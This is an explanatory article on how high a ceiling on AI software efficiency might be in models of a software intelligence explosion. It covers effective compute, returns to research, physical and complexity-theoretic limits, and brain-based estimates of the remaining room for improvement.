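# Ceilings on Software Efficiency in Models of an Intelligence Explosion

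## What a ceiling on software efficiency is

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating AI progress on the same computer hardware. AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better or more numerous researchers, and they then improve the software again. The mathematician I. J. Good described the general idea in 1965, arguing that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. A software-only loop could be much faster than one that needs new chips, because a chip factory takes years to build, while existing machines can run a new algorithm as soon as it exists.

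No algorithm can draw unlimited capability from a given amount of computation, so such a loop has to end. The ceiling on software efficiency is the most that any software could achieve on the given hardware, and the loop would have to end there at the latest. Some authors call this ceiling the "effective limit". Its position is very uncertain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that it is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of the first AI systems able to take over AI research. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so the range is from a million-fold to a ten-quadrillion-fold improvement.

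### Computation, software and effective compute

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, trace AI progress to two sources, more computation and better software. Developers can get more computation by spending more on chips or by waiting for better ones. Software here means nearly everything except the chips, including the network's design, the training algorithm, the choice and cleaning of data, fine-tuning, prompting, and the "scaffolding" that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages.

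Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation, relative to the methods of a base year. Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by the physical computation used in training. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and its methods get 100 times as much out of each operation as base-year methods did. Its effective compute is 10²⁷ × 100 = 10²⁹. A company using base-year methods would have needed 10²⁹ operations to train an equally good model.

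Effective compute is a convenient measure because it puts chips and software on one scale, where their orders of magnitude (OOMs) can be added. Ajeya Cotra used it in her "bio anchors" report, a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how later forecasting models adopted it. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year and that software accounts for half of that progress. By their estimate, a software ceiling six OOMs away would leave room for six years of AI progress at the recent overall pace.

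### Why the loop needs an end

AI research is fully automated once AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Davidson and Houlden call such AI ASARA. From then on, improving software efficiency also increases research labor, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time while the workforce doubles, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. But ideas may get harder to find more quickly. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third eighteen, the doublings take two months, then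 three, then four and a half. The tipping point between speeding up and slowing down is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, because twice as many researchers then finish it in the same time.

The number r describes this balance. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work anyone has ever put into the problem) doubles. If r is 2, for example, doubling the effort quadruples efficiency. With AI doing the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below. Davidson and Houlden count smarter AI as an efficiency gain, as well as cheaper AI. If a new model speeds up research as much as twice as many copies of the old one would, they record one doubling. Their median estimate of r is 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could either accelerate or slow down.

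The accelerating version of the toy model is missing something, because it fits infinitely many doublings into eight months. The sum of the waits, 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + …, never passes 8. Software is a million times as efficient as at the start with less than a day to go, and a trillion times as efficient with under four minutes to go. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a more elaborate model and finds that the conditions for a lasting acceleration are the same conditions under which the technology level becomes infinite in finite time, so the problem is not specific to the numbers chosen here.

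In the reading reported by *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), the infinity marks the point where the model breaks down. Nobody takes it literally. World population once seemed to follow the same kind of curve. According to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the doubling that began in the year 0 took 1,100 years, the one that began in 1900 took 60, and the next took 40. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated this acceleration and predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* notes that the population was still finite a month before that date. Growth had started to slow in the late 1960s because families were having fewer children, long before the planet ran out of room.

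r cannot stay above 1 forever. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) attributes this to computational and physical limits, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill conclude that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-shaped curve. The growth equations contain no such limit, so a modeller has to add one. Davidson and Houlden place a ceiling on software and lower r with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling.

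### Less computation or more capability

A developer can use a hundredfold gain in software efficiency to reproduce last year's model with a hundredth of the computation, or to train a better model with the same amount. These are the downward and upward ways of measuring the gain. Most measurements of past progress are downward, with researchers fixing a level of capability and tracking how little computation it takes to reach it. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant measure is upward, because the question is how much capability can improve on fixed hardware.

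The direction matters only if the gain from an innovation varies with scale, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives reasons to think some gains do. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, produces a downward gain but hardly any upward gain. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using about 3% of the teacher's training computation, but copying a teacher does not take a developer past the best model it already has. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps most when training the largest models. In an experiment that Epoch AI cites, its advantage over the older LSTM design was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶.

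The ceilings can also lie far apart. The downward limit is easy to picture. No software will ever get expert performance out of a pocket calculator, as Davidson and Houlden point out, or train a general AI with the computation that GPT-4 needs for one pass through its network. If an expert-level system takes 10²⁷ operations to train, a downward gain of twelve OOMs would cut that to 10¹⁵. Davidson and Houlden put the human brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second, and one second is far too little time for a person to learn a profession.

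Twelve OOMs upward, by contrast, means spending the same 10²⁷ operations and getting the system that base-year methods would have produced from 10³⁹. Whether that is possible is an open question, and the calculator example has no bearing on it. A large data centre has more computation than one expert mind needs, and better software could use the surplus for more copies, longer thought or a different and stronger kind of mind. Davidson and Houlden therefore present their figures for the room for improvement above human learning as upward gains, and suspect that the room for downward gains is much smaller.

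The upward measure also has a weakness, because nobody has trained a model with 10³⁹ operations and any estimate of what one could do is an extrapolation. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep adding as much capability as it has in recent years. If it adds less, a ceiling many orders of magnitude up could still allow only a modest gain in what AI can do.

### Ceilings, speed limits and fizzles

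A ceiling limits how efficient software can become. Eth and Davidson argue that one must exist because a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite, if incredibly large, number of distinct algorithms, and one of them must be the best. This shows that there is a ceiling but gives almost no indication of how high it is.

The limit on how fast software can improve is separate from the ceiling on its efficiency. Signals need time to cross the hardware, and a new frontier model takes about three months to train, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Even without a ceiling, the last minutes of the toy model, with a doubling every few seconds, would be impossible. Forethought guesses that the theoretical maximum is about 100 times the recent pace, so effective compute would double roughly every day instead of every three months.

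Experiments may impose a much lower limit. The number of AI researchers can grow on fixed hardware, but the computation available for testing their ideas does not grow with it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates the maximum pace of progress if the supply of AI researchers were unlimited. The result depends on how far extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. With values that economists have estimated for the wider economy, the maximum is between 2 and 100 times the starting pace. If thinking substitutes for experiments a little more easily, the maximum exceeds 1,000 times. It is far from clear that estimates from the wider economy apply to AI research. A speed limit alone also does not stop progress, since software that can never improve at more than ten times today's pace still gets as far as the ceiling allows, only later.

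A fizzle happens when r is below 1, and it doesn't require a ceiling. In the slowing version of the toy model, efficiency keeps doubling forever, but the first ten doublings take about 19 years and the first twenty about 1,100 years. A million-fold improvement is therefore possible in principle but too slow to matter in practice. The experiment bottleneck can also cause a fizzle. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a separate work despite its title, shows that if computation and research labour are poor substitutes, effective research effort has an upper bound however many AI researchers there are. The loop then explodes only if returns are high enough that a constant number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without any AI.

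Some fizzles would still involve rapid progress. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software improves roughly 30-fold in a bit under a year. Other fizzles may begin as explosions, if r starts above 1 and drops below it while software is still far from the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden consider it plausible but unlikely that the ceiling is more than ten OOMs away and that returns also stay favourable until software gets close to it.

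On a graph of efficiency over time, a fizzle looks much the same as the approach to a ceiling, because in both cases each doubling takes longer than the last. In practice, more research can still improve efficiency during a fizzle, though each gain takes more work, whereas at the ceiling only more or better hardware will help.

### What depends on the ceiling's position

The more room software has to improve, the more capable AI becomes before it needs new hardware. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software efficiency rises quickly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows. Further progress requires new chip designs, which take many months to become working chips, and new factories, which take years to build. Significantly superhuman AI therefore arrives only after long delays and an industrial expansion. In another scenario, software efficiency rises by six or more orders of magnitude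 within months. The resulting AI is good enough to shorten the delays in chip-making, and the next phase begins before anyone notices a slowdown.

The two scenarios also differ in who has control. A software explosion favours whoever already owns the chips and the best algorithms, most likely companies in the United States. If progress requires new hardware, the countries that supply the semiconductor industry, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, also have some influence.

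The ceiling affects how fast software efficiency improves as well as how far. As long as r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and a higher ceiling lets the acceleration continue for longer. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) therefore links very high limits to an extreme maximum pace as well as to extreme final capabilities, though it adds that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before those limits are reached. If r is below 1 from the start, the first doubling is the fastest, and raising an already high ceiling makes little difference to progress in the years that follow.

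## What physics and information theory rule out

Physics and mathematics set proven limits on computers and on learning, but the best-known limits do not directly give a ceiling on software efficiency. That ceiling is the most capability a given number of operations can produce, and these limits apply to other quantities, such as the energy an operation uses or the number of examples a learner needs.

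### Landauer's limit on chips

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Forethought turns this into a limit on chips. An arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, so it erases 8 of its 16 input bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 erasures per operation to allow for intermediate steps. A perfect chip could then perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The chips of early 2025 managed about 10¹³, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 OOMs. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the present kind of chip can achieve only about two of those OOMs.

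The 6.5 OOMs are all room for hardware improvement, because Landauer's limit applies to operations per joule, whereas software efficiency is capability per operation. Even on chips that had reached the limit, a better training algorithm would get more capability from the same number of operations and the same heat. Forethought therefore makes a separate estimate for software, which starts from the human brain and comes to about 13 OOMs, and adds the two figures. In a software intelligence explosion the chips stay the same, so their distance from Landauer's limit does not affect how far the explosion goes.

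Reversible computing could raise even the hardware limit, because Landauer's argument covers only operations that destroy information. An ordinary adder turns 3 and 5 into 8, and the inputs can't be recovered from the 8 alone. A reversible adder would output both the 8 and the 3, so the 5 could be worked out. Because it erases nothing, Landauer's limit sets no minimum on the heat it produces. Forethought thinks such chips could conceivably exceed 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule but doesn't estimate by how much. They would not change the ceiling on capability per operation.

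*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, lists other physical limits. Signals cannot travel faster than light, Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a finite space with finite energy can hold. These limits also constrain the machine and do not determine what a program can do with it. According to the report, such limits make it hard to predict whether any particular capability is possible.

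### The entropy of text

Information theory's limits apply more directly to learning. Developers first train a language model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model's loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero, but it is impossible for ordinary text. For example, many names could follow "My sister's name is", even given complete knowledge of English.

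The entropy of text is the loss of the best possible predictor, one that knows the true probability of every continuation. Any other predictor has a loss equal to the entropy plus a penalty for the difference between its probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so no predictor can have a loss below the entropy.

Scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, represent this floor as a constant. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the results of more than 400 training runs to the formula

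L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink towards zero as the model and its data grow. E, the irreducible loss, remains. Their estimate of E was 1.69, which is the uncertainty of a choice among about 5.4 equally likely tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size of their own Chinchilla model, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Only 0.25 of that lies above the floor.

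The floor, E, is an extrapolation, so we can't be sure this ceiling is as near as it looks. When Epoch AI refitted the same data in 2024, it estimated E at 1.82, which shrank the gap between a Chinchilla-sized model's loss and the floor to about 0.16. E also includes loss from anything this type of network would fail to learn at any size, so the true entropy of the text may be lower than either estimate.

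More importantly, entropy does not measure computation. The entropy of text does not rule out a future algorithm that reaches a loss of 1.70 with a millionth of the operations that today's methods would need. Entropy can also be zero when prediction takes an enormous amount of computation. If a text gives the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves, in order of size, the product fully determines the primes. The ideal predictor has no loss on those tokens, although there may be no way to compute them in a reasonable time.

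The average loss is also a poor guide to how much more capable a model can become. Much of the loss comes from names and phrasing that the writer could have chosen differently. Tokens that depend on unusual skill, such as the decisive step of a proof, are rare, so a model can get much better at predicting them while its average loss barely changes. Models can also learn from sources other than human text. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by training on its own games. The entropy of human games therefore did not limit how well it could play.

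### How many examples a learner needs

Learning theory also gives lower bounds on the number of examples needed to learn a rule. In the simplest case, each example has a yes-or-no label, which supplies at most one bit of information. A learner that must identify one rule among 2ᵏ possibilities therefore needs at least k examples in the worst case, regardless of its algorithm or the speed of its computer.

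Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning led to lower bounds on how many random examples a learner needs to reach a small error rate, ε. The number is at least on the order of d/ε, where d, the "VC dimension", is the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. For rules that add up 100 weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, d is 101, so an error rate of 1% takes on the order of 10,000 examples. If the rule could be any function of 100 yes-or-no features, d is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which would require more examples than any learner will ever see.

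The answer therefore depends on which rules the learner has to consider. What an AI researcher has to learn must fall between these extremes, since people do learn it, but nobody knows its dimension. The bound also assumes that examples arrive at random. Suppose a learner must find the point on a scale where "no" turns into "yes", to within 1% of the scale's length. With random examples, it needs on the order of 100. If it can choose its examples and always asks about the middle of the remaining range, seven are enough. Developers count choosing and generating data as part of software, so better software can change which bound applies. No bound of this kind determines how many operations the learner must perform on each example.

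### The ideal predictor

Algorithmic information theory defines the best possible learner. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can calculate them, while a million coin flips almost certainly need a program about as long as the list of results.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff built a method of prediction on this idea. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each one a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is its length in bits. It then predicts with the weighted average of their predictions. If the true probabilities come from a program K bits long, the method's total loss is at most about K bits more than that of a predictor that knew the program from the start, however much data it sees. If a billion-bit program captured all the regularities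 in the world's text, the excess would be at most about a billion bits.

Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action. His theoretical agent, AIXI, weighs every computable environment it might be in and plans for the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-wrote, calls this "universal AI" and treats it as the endpoint of machine intelligence. The paper's scale starts at AGI, which roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is next, defined as outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. AIXI is at the top because no agent can have a higher average score across all computable tasks when simpler tasks count for more. A specialised system, such as a large language model, may do better on a narrower set of tasks.

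No computer can run AIXI or Solomonoff induction. The predictor would have to know which programs will eventually print the data, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can answer such questions. Computable approximations improve with more computation, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains in intelligence. AIXI therefore describes the endpoint for unlimited computation, but doesn't give a number for the software ceiling, which is the endpoint for a fixed amount of computation, such as 10²⁷ operations.

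Another of Hutter's results does take running time into account. For sufficiently large inputs, the algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* solves any precisely specified problem at most about five times slower than the fastest program that provably solves it. It searches for proofs that programs are correct and fast, and runs the best program found so far. This search adds a fixed running time far too long for any real computer, so the result doesn't put practical software within a factor of five of its ceiling.

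### Lower bounds from complexity theory

Complexity theorists have proved lower limits on the number of steps that particular problems require. Sorting is the standard example. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and each comparison of two items has two outcomes, so telling all the orders apart takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons, or roughly n log n. Merge sort needs about that many, so no other method based on comparisons can do substantially better.

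Many textbook problems already have algorithms that match the best known lower bound. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced 113 families of algorithms, one for each problem. Nearly half had barely improved since the first algorithm, while 14% had made enormous gains, typically by going from exponential to polynomial running time. To find out whether the slow families could still improve, Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, compared the best algorithm for each problem with the best lower bound. The two match in 64% of the families and are close in a further 15%.

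"Optimal" here ignores constant factors. An algorithm that takes 10 million × n log n steps counts as equal to one that takes 10 × n log n, although the second is a million times faster. A gain of six OOMs, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range for the software ceiling, could therefore come entirely from constant factors, which these bounds don't limit. This gap in the proofs is not much evidence that such gains are available, since Sherry and Thompson found little systematic change in the constants of the algorithm families they could check.

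According to Liu, 15% of the bounds also depend on conjectures, either P ≠ NP or the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH). SETH and the weaker exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concern satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables makes a logical formula true. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under ETH, even a simple version of the problem always takes 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 one of OpenAI's models proved ETH false, and SETH with it, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, the new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n. Liu's lower bounds for maximum flow and for sequence alignment, which biologists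 use to compare DNA, both relied on SETH, so their proofs no longer hold.

No real calculation became faster as a result. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Satisfiability programs had already become faster in practice without any change in the theory. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Szeider and two colleagues ran 2019 satisfiability programs on 1999-era hardware and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. They concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

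Matrix multiplication matters most directly for AI because it makes up most of the work of training a neural network. The schoolbook method multiplies two n × n matrices in about n³ steps. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) puts the best known exponent at 2.376 in 1990 and 2.371 in August 2026. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October, then proved in November that 2.25 is optimal for arithmetic circuits. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that this possibility had never occurred to him. The exponent had barely moved for 36 years even though it was well above that limit. For matrices with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constants, those years of work saved less than 5% of the steps, and the October result cut the remaining steps to a third.

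With the November theorem's exponent of 2.25, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows would take 10⁹ steps instead of the schoolbook method's 10¹², so faster multiplication could save about three orders of magnitude. In practice it would save much less, because the constants in such algorithms tend to be huge. Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of the 1990 method or its successors. The theorem does not limit the savings from doing fewer matrix multiplications. For example, a training method that learns as much from a thousandth of the data skips 99.9% of them.

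Most complexity bounds also concern exact answers to the hardest possible inputs, and learning rarely needs either. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and every known exact method takes more than polynomial time. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) shows how the running time falls to polynomial when a good route is enough. For ordinary distances, a method from 1976 guarantees a route at most one and a half times as long as the shortest. A useful AI system likewise only has to be right often enough on the problems it is given. A lower bound for that would need an exact description of those problems and how often each occurs, which nobody can write for AI research.

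### Obstacles without a proof

Genewein and colleagues also list seven obstacles that could slow or stop AI between human level and superintelligence. Good training data may run out, and demand for money, energy and chips may outgrow supply. Neural networks may prove inadequate. Research may keep getting harder, or governments and companies may slow it deliberately. Developers may have no way to measure and reward abilities beyond their own, which the report calls the "evaluation problem". Models that learn from human concepts may also be unable to form new ones. The report suggests countermeasures for each obstacle, such as synthetic data for the data shortage, and leaves open the balance between obstacles and countermeasures.

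The last obstacle, the "abstraction barrier", comes closest to a ceiling near human level. Alexander Lerchner, another co-author of the report, proposed it. The report's example is a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. It seems very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. If the barrier is real, a single AI might stay near human level, although large groups of AIs could still go further. Results such as the refutation of ETH are some evidence against the hypothesis, but they answer questions people had already posed, in concepts people had already defined. Even if Lerchner is right, the barrier limits only one way of training. A method that formed new concepts from raw observations would be better software, so the ceiling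 on software efficiency would lie above the barrier.

### From a limit to its distance

Eth and Davidson prove that software efficiency has a ceiling from the fact that fixed hardware can run only a finite number of algorithms. Their proof does not establish how far away the ceiling is. A machine with 10¹⁸ bits of memory can hold up to 2 to the power 10¹⁸ different programs, a number with about 3 × 10¹⁷ digits.

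The lower bound that most clearly applies to an AI system is the kind Liu calls "trivial", that an algorithm must at least read its input. Suppose an expert-level system has to take in a billion bits, roughly the text of two hundred books. At 8 bits per operation, that takes about 10⁸ operations. A training run of 10²⁷ operations could then be 19 OOMs above the minimum, since no one has proved a higher bound. Davidson and Houlden's range stops at 16 OOMs, and they suspect that downward gains like this one have less room than upward gains. For upward gains, not even a trivial theorem limits the capability that 10²⁷ operations can produce.

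The lack of a proof that AI software is near its ceiling is not evidence that the ceiling is far away. Liu notes that many algorithms were optimal for decades before researchers found the techniques to prove it. No theorem yet places the ceiling within a useful range, so estimates of its distance have to rely on evidence about existing learners.

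## Estimates that start from the human brain

The human brain is the most capable general learner anyone has studied, and researchers have rough estimates of how much computation it performs. Davidson and Houlden use it as a reference point. They first compare the computation needed to train an AI researcher with the computation in a human lifetime of learning, and find a gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs). They then guess that a learner could be another 4 to 10 OOMs more efficient than a person. Their growth model uses the total of 6 to 16 OOMs.

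### From the first AI researcher to the brain

The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a person who takes 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, to become an expert uses roughly 10²⁴ operations. Davidson and Houlden assume that a developer trains ASARA, the first AI able to take over AI research, with 10²⁸ operations, a tenth of what Epoch AI expects the largest AI company to be capable of by the end of the decade. On these figures, training ASARA takes 10,000 times as much computation as training a person, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude.

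The gap measures efficiency only if both kinds of training produce equally good researchers. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that an operation inside ASARA is as useful for AI research as an operation inside an expert's brain. This fits their definition of ASARA, in which 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher. At a company with 1,000 researchers, they would do the work of 900,000 people. Chips that perform 10²¹ operations per second could train ASARA in about four months and then run the equivalent of a million brains. These numbers are consistent with each other, but that isn't evidence that training the first AI researcher will take 10²⁸ operations.

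The choice of 10²⁸ matters because the estimate leaves more room for improvement if training the first AI researcher takes more operations. If a developer could train it with 10²⁶ operations, the gap to the brain would be 2 OOMs rather than 4, and the ceiling would be closer by the same amount.

How much computation the brain performs is also disputed. Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* starts from researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes pass through the brain's synapses each second. Byrnes thinks the top of that range is too cautious and treats 10¹⁴ operations per second, about what a single high-end gaming card performs, as a very conservative upper bound on what human-level AI requires. At that rate, a lifetime of learning would take 10²³ operations, and the gap to ASARA would be 5 OOMs.

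A commenter on the essay objects that synaptic operations are highly sparse. Only a few synapses are active at any moment, whereas graphics chips are built for dense arithmetic and cannot efficiently skip the idle connections. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), the engineer Jacob Cannell guesses that a brain's 10¹⁴ sparse operations per second are worth about 10¹⁶ dense ones, and that training an equivalent artificial network would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. That puts the gap to ASARA at 2 to 4 OOMs, within Davidson and Houlden's range of 2 to 6.

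### Seven ways to outdo a brain

Human learning is not the best possible learning. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on it and give each a range.

| Source of the gain | Range | Why a better learner could do this |
|---|---|---|
| Undertraining | 10 to 100,000 times | A lifetime supplies very little data for so large a network |
| Irrelevant data | 3 to 10 times | People spend at most eight hours a day learning what their job requires |
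| Data quality | 3 to 300 times | AI could prepare far better teaching material, including examples of superhuman work |
| Physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Brain signals are slow, and each synapse learns only from its surroundings |
| Human variation | 3 to 10 times | One mind could combine the best mutations found in different people |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 times | Evolution searches blindly and has to fit its design into a genome |
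| Coordination | 3 to 10 times | Copies of an AI could share their internal states instead of talking |
| All seven multiplied | about 7,000 to 90 trillion times | |

Some of these figures are calculated. The low end for irrelevant data comes from comparing eight hours of study a day with the 24 hours an AI could manage. The high end for human variation comes from a rough estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would therefore take a little over three doublings, or about ten times the computation.

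The estimate for physical constraints is based on an argument, without a calculation. Unlike a Transformer, a brain can't reuse the same connection strengths in different places, so it has to learn similar skills separately in each part of the network. Its synapses also adjust to nearby activity, while an artificial network can trace an error at the output back to every connection that contributed to it. But computer chips have constraints too, such as slow access to memory, and evolution could adapt the brain's hardware and software to each other, which is impossible when the chips are fixed. Davidson and Houlden say it is hard to know how these considerations balance out, and estimate "maybe 3-100X".

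Better learning rules are the most open-ended item. The human genome holds at most about 10⁹ bits, which limits how complicated an inherited learning algorithm can be. An AI could write a much longer algorithm, or put knowledge directly into the program instead of having the program learn it. The upper figure of 30 doesn't follow from either possibility.

The low ends multiply to about 4 OOMs and the high ends to about 14. Davidson and Houlden think 14 is extremely high and suspect that some gains are counted under more than one heading, so they reduce it to 10. Their suspicion is reasonable, because good teaching material is relevant almost by definition, so the two data gains overlap, and the mutations that make some people cleverer may work by improving the brain's learning rules. But no calculation supports a cut of exactly four OOMs. The version first posted on the forum LessWrong gave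 the total of the high ends as 12. When a commenter added them up and got 14, Tom Davidson corrected the total but kept the reduced figure at 10, which raised the allowance for double counting from two OOMs to four without any new argument about how much the gains overlap.

In February 2025, Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill used the same method in an earlier estimate for Forethought, which found that software could improve by 9 to 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of 13. They started from a hypothetical GPT-6 trained with 10²⁹ operations, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That put the gap to the brain at 5 OOMs. They added 4 to 12 OOMs for improvements on the brain, a range taken from Davidson's then-unpublished work. Including better chips raises their total to 19 OOMs. Including more chips as well raises it to 24 using energy captured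 on Earth, or 33 using all the energy of the Sun.

The midpoint fell from 13 to 11 between February and August. Half of the drop came from assuming a smaller training run for the AI, and half from lowering the top of the range above the brain from 12 to 10. The two estimates have the same author, the same anchor and mostly the same list, so their agreement adds little confidence.

### What happens when extremes add up

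Multiplying all the low ends and then all the high ends overstates the uncertainty in the total. If the seven gains are independent and each is log-uniform, meaning that every OOM within its range is equally likely, the total averages about 8.9 OOMs, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. It falls between 6.6 and 11.2 about 90% of the time. Totals near 4 or 14 almost never occur, because all seven gains would have to be near the same end of their ranges, and the chance that all seven are in the top tenth, for example, is one in ten million.

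The range of 4 to 14 is much too wide if the errors in the seven guesses are independent, but they may well not be. Davidson and Houlden made all seven guesses, and people who are too cautious about one unfamiliar quantity are likely to be too cautious about the next. If the seven gains always moved together, the total could fall anywhere from 4 to 14, with a standard deviation of about 2.9. The true spread is probably somewhere between these two cases, assuming the ranges themselves are right, which this calculation doesn't test.

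Cutting the top of the range from 14 to 10 while leaving the bottom at 4 moves the middle to 7, and in the independent calculation only about one total in ten is below 7. Double counting is a good reason to lower the middle, but it should lower the bottom too. If better data and more relevant data are partly the same improvement, even the cautious version of the sum counts that improvement twice, so the bottom should be less than 4.

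Davidson and Houlden then add extremes a second time. The smallest gap to the brain plus the smallest gain beyond it gives 6 OOMs, and the largest gap plus the largest gain gives 16. Their simulation samples the distance uniformly from this range, so it treats 6 as being as likely as 11. Treating all the pieces as independent and ignoring overlap would give a mean of 12.9 OOMs and a standard deviation of 1.8.

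Undertraining contributes more to these results than any other item, accounting for about a third of the average gain beyond the brain and two-thirds of the variance. The other six gains multiply to between 3 and 9 OOMs.

### Whether the brain is undertrained

The argument that the brain is undertrained relies on a rule for training language models. Jordan Hoffmann's team at DeepMind found that a developer with a fixed amount of computation gets the best model by using about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio in their Chinchilla model. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as its parameters and count one data point per second for 30 years, or 10⁹ in all. By the Chinchilla rule, a network that large should get 2 × 10¹⁵ data points, which would take about 63 million years at one per second.

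A much smaller network with more data could therefore match the brain with less computation, if the rule applies. In the formula from the same DeepMind work, limited data adds 1.24 to the loss of a network with 10¹⁴ parameters and 10⁹ tokens, while limited parameters add only 0.007, so nearly all the parameters are wasted. The most efficient way to reach the same loss is to train about 250 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens, which takes about 47,000 times less computation, or 4.7 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden first read a gain of more than 5 OOMs off a chart, and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu then calculated it properly and got 4.5. This result is near the top of their range of 10 to 100,000 times.

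The calculation also shows that the formula, with these constants, doesn't describe people. If it did, 30 years of experience would leave a person no better at prediction than a language model with 250 million parameters, about a sixth of the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. People can do AI research, which a model of that size can't.

The argument could still work if brains follow a formula of the same shape with better constants. But the ideal ratio of data to parameters depends on those constants, and nobody has measured them for a brain. The brain may learn from so little data because it is so large. In that case, a smaller network with the same learning algorithm would need far more data to match it, and the saving could be much less than 4.5 OOMs. The writer Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists human data efficiency among the anomalies that the usual account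 of scaling can't explain, because people appear to learn from several OOMs less data than the Chinchilla-scale amounts that neural networks need.

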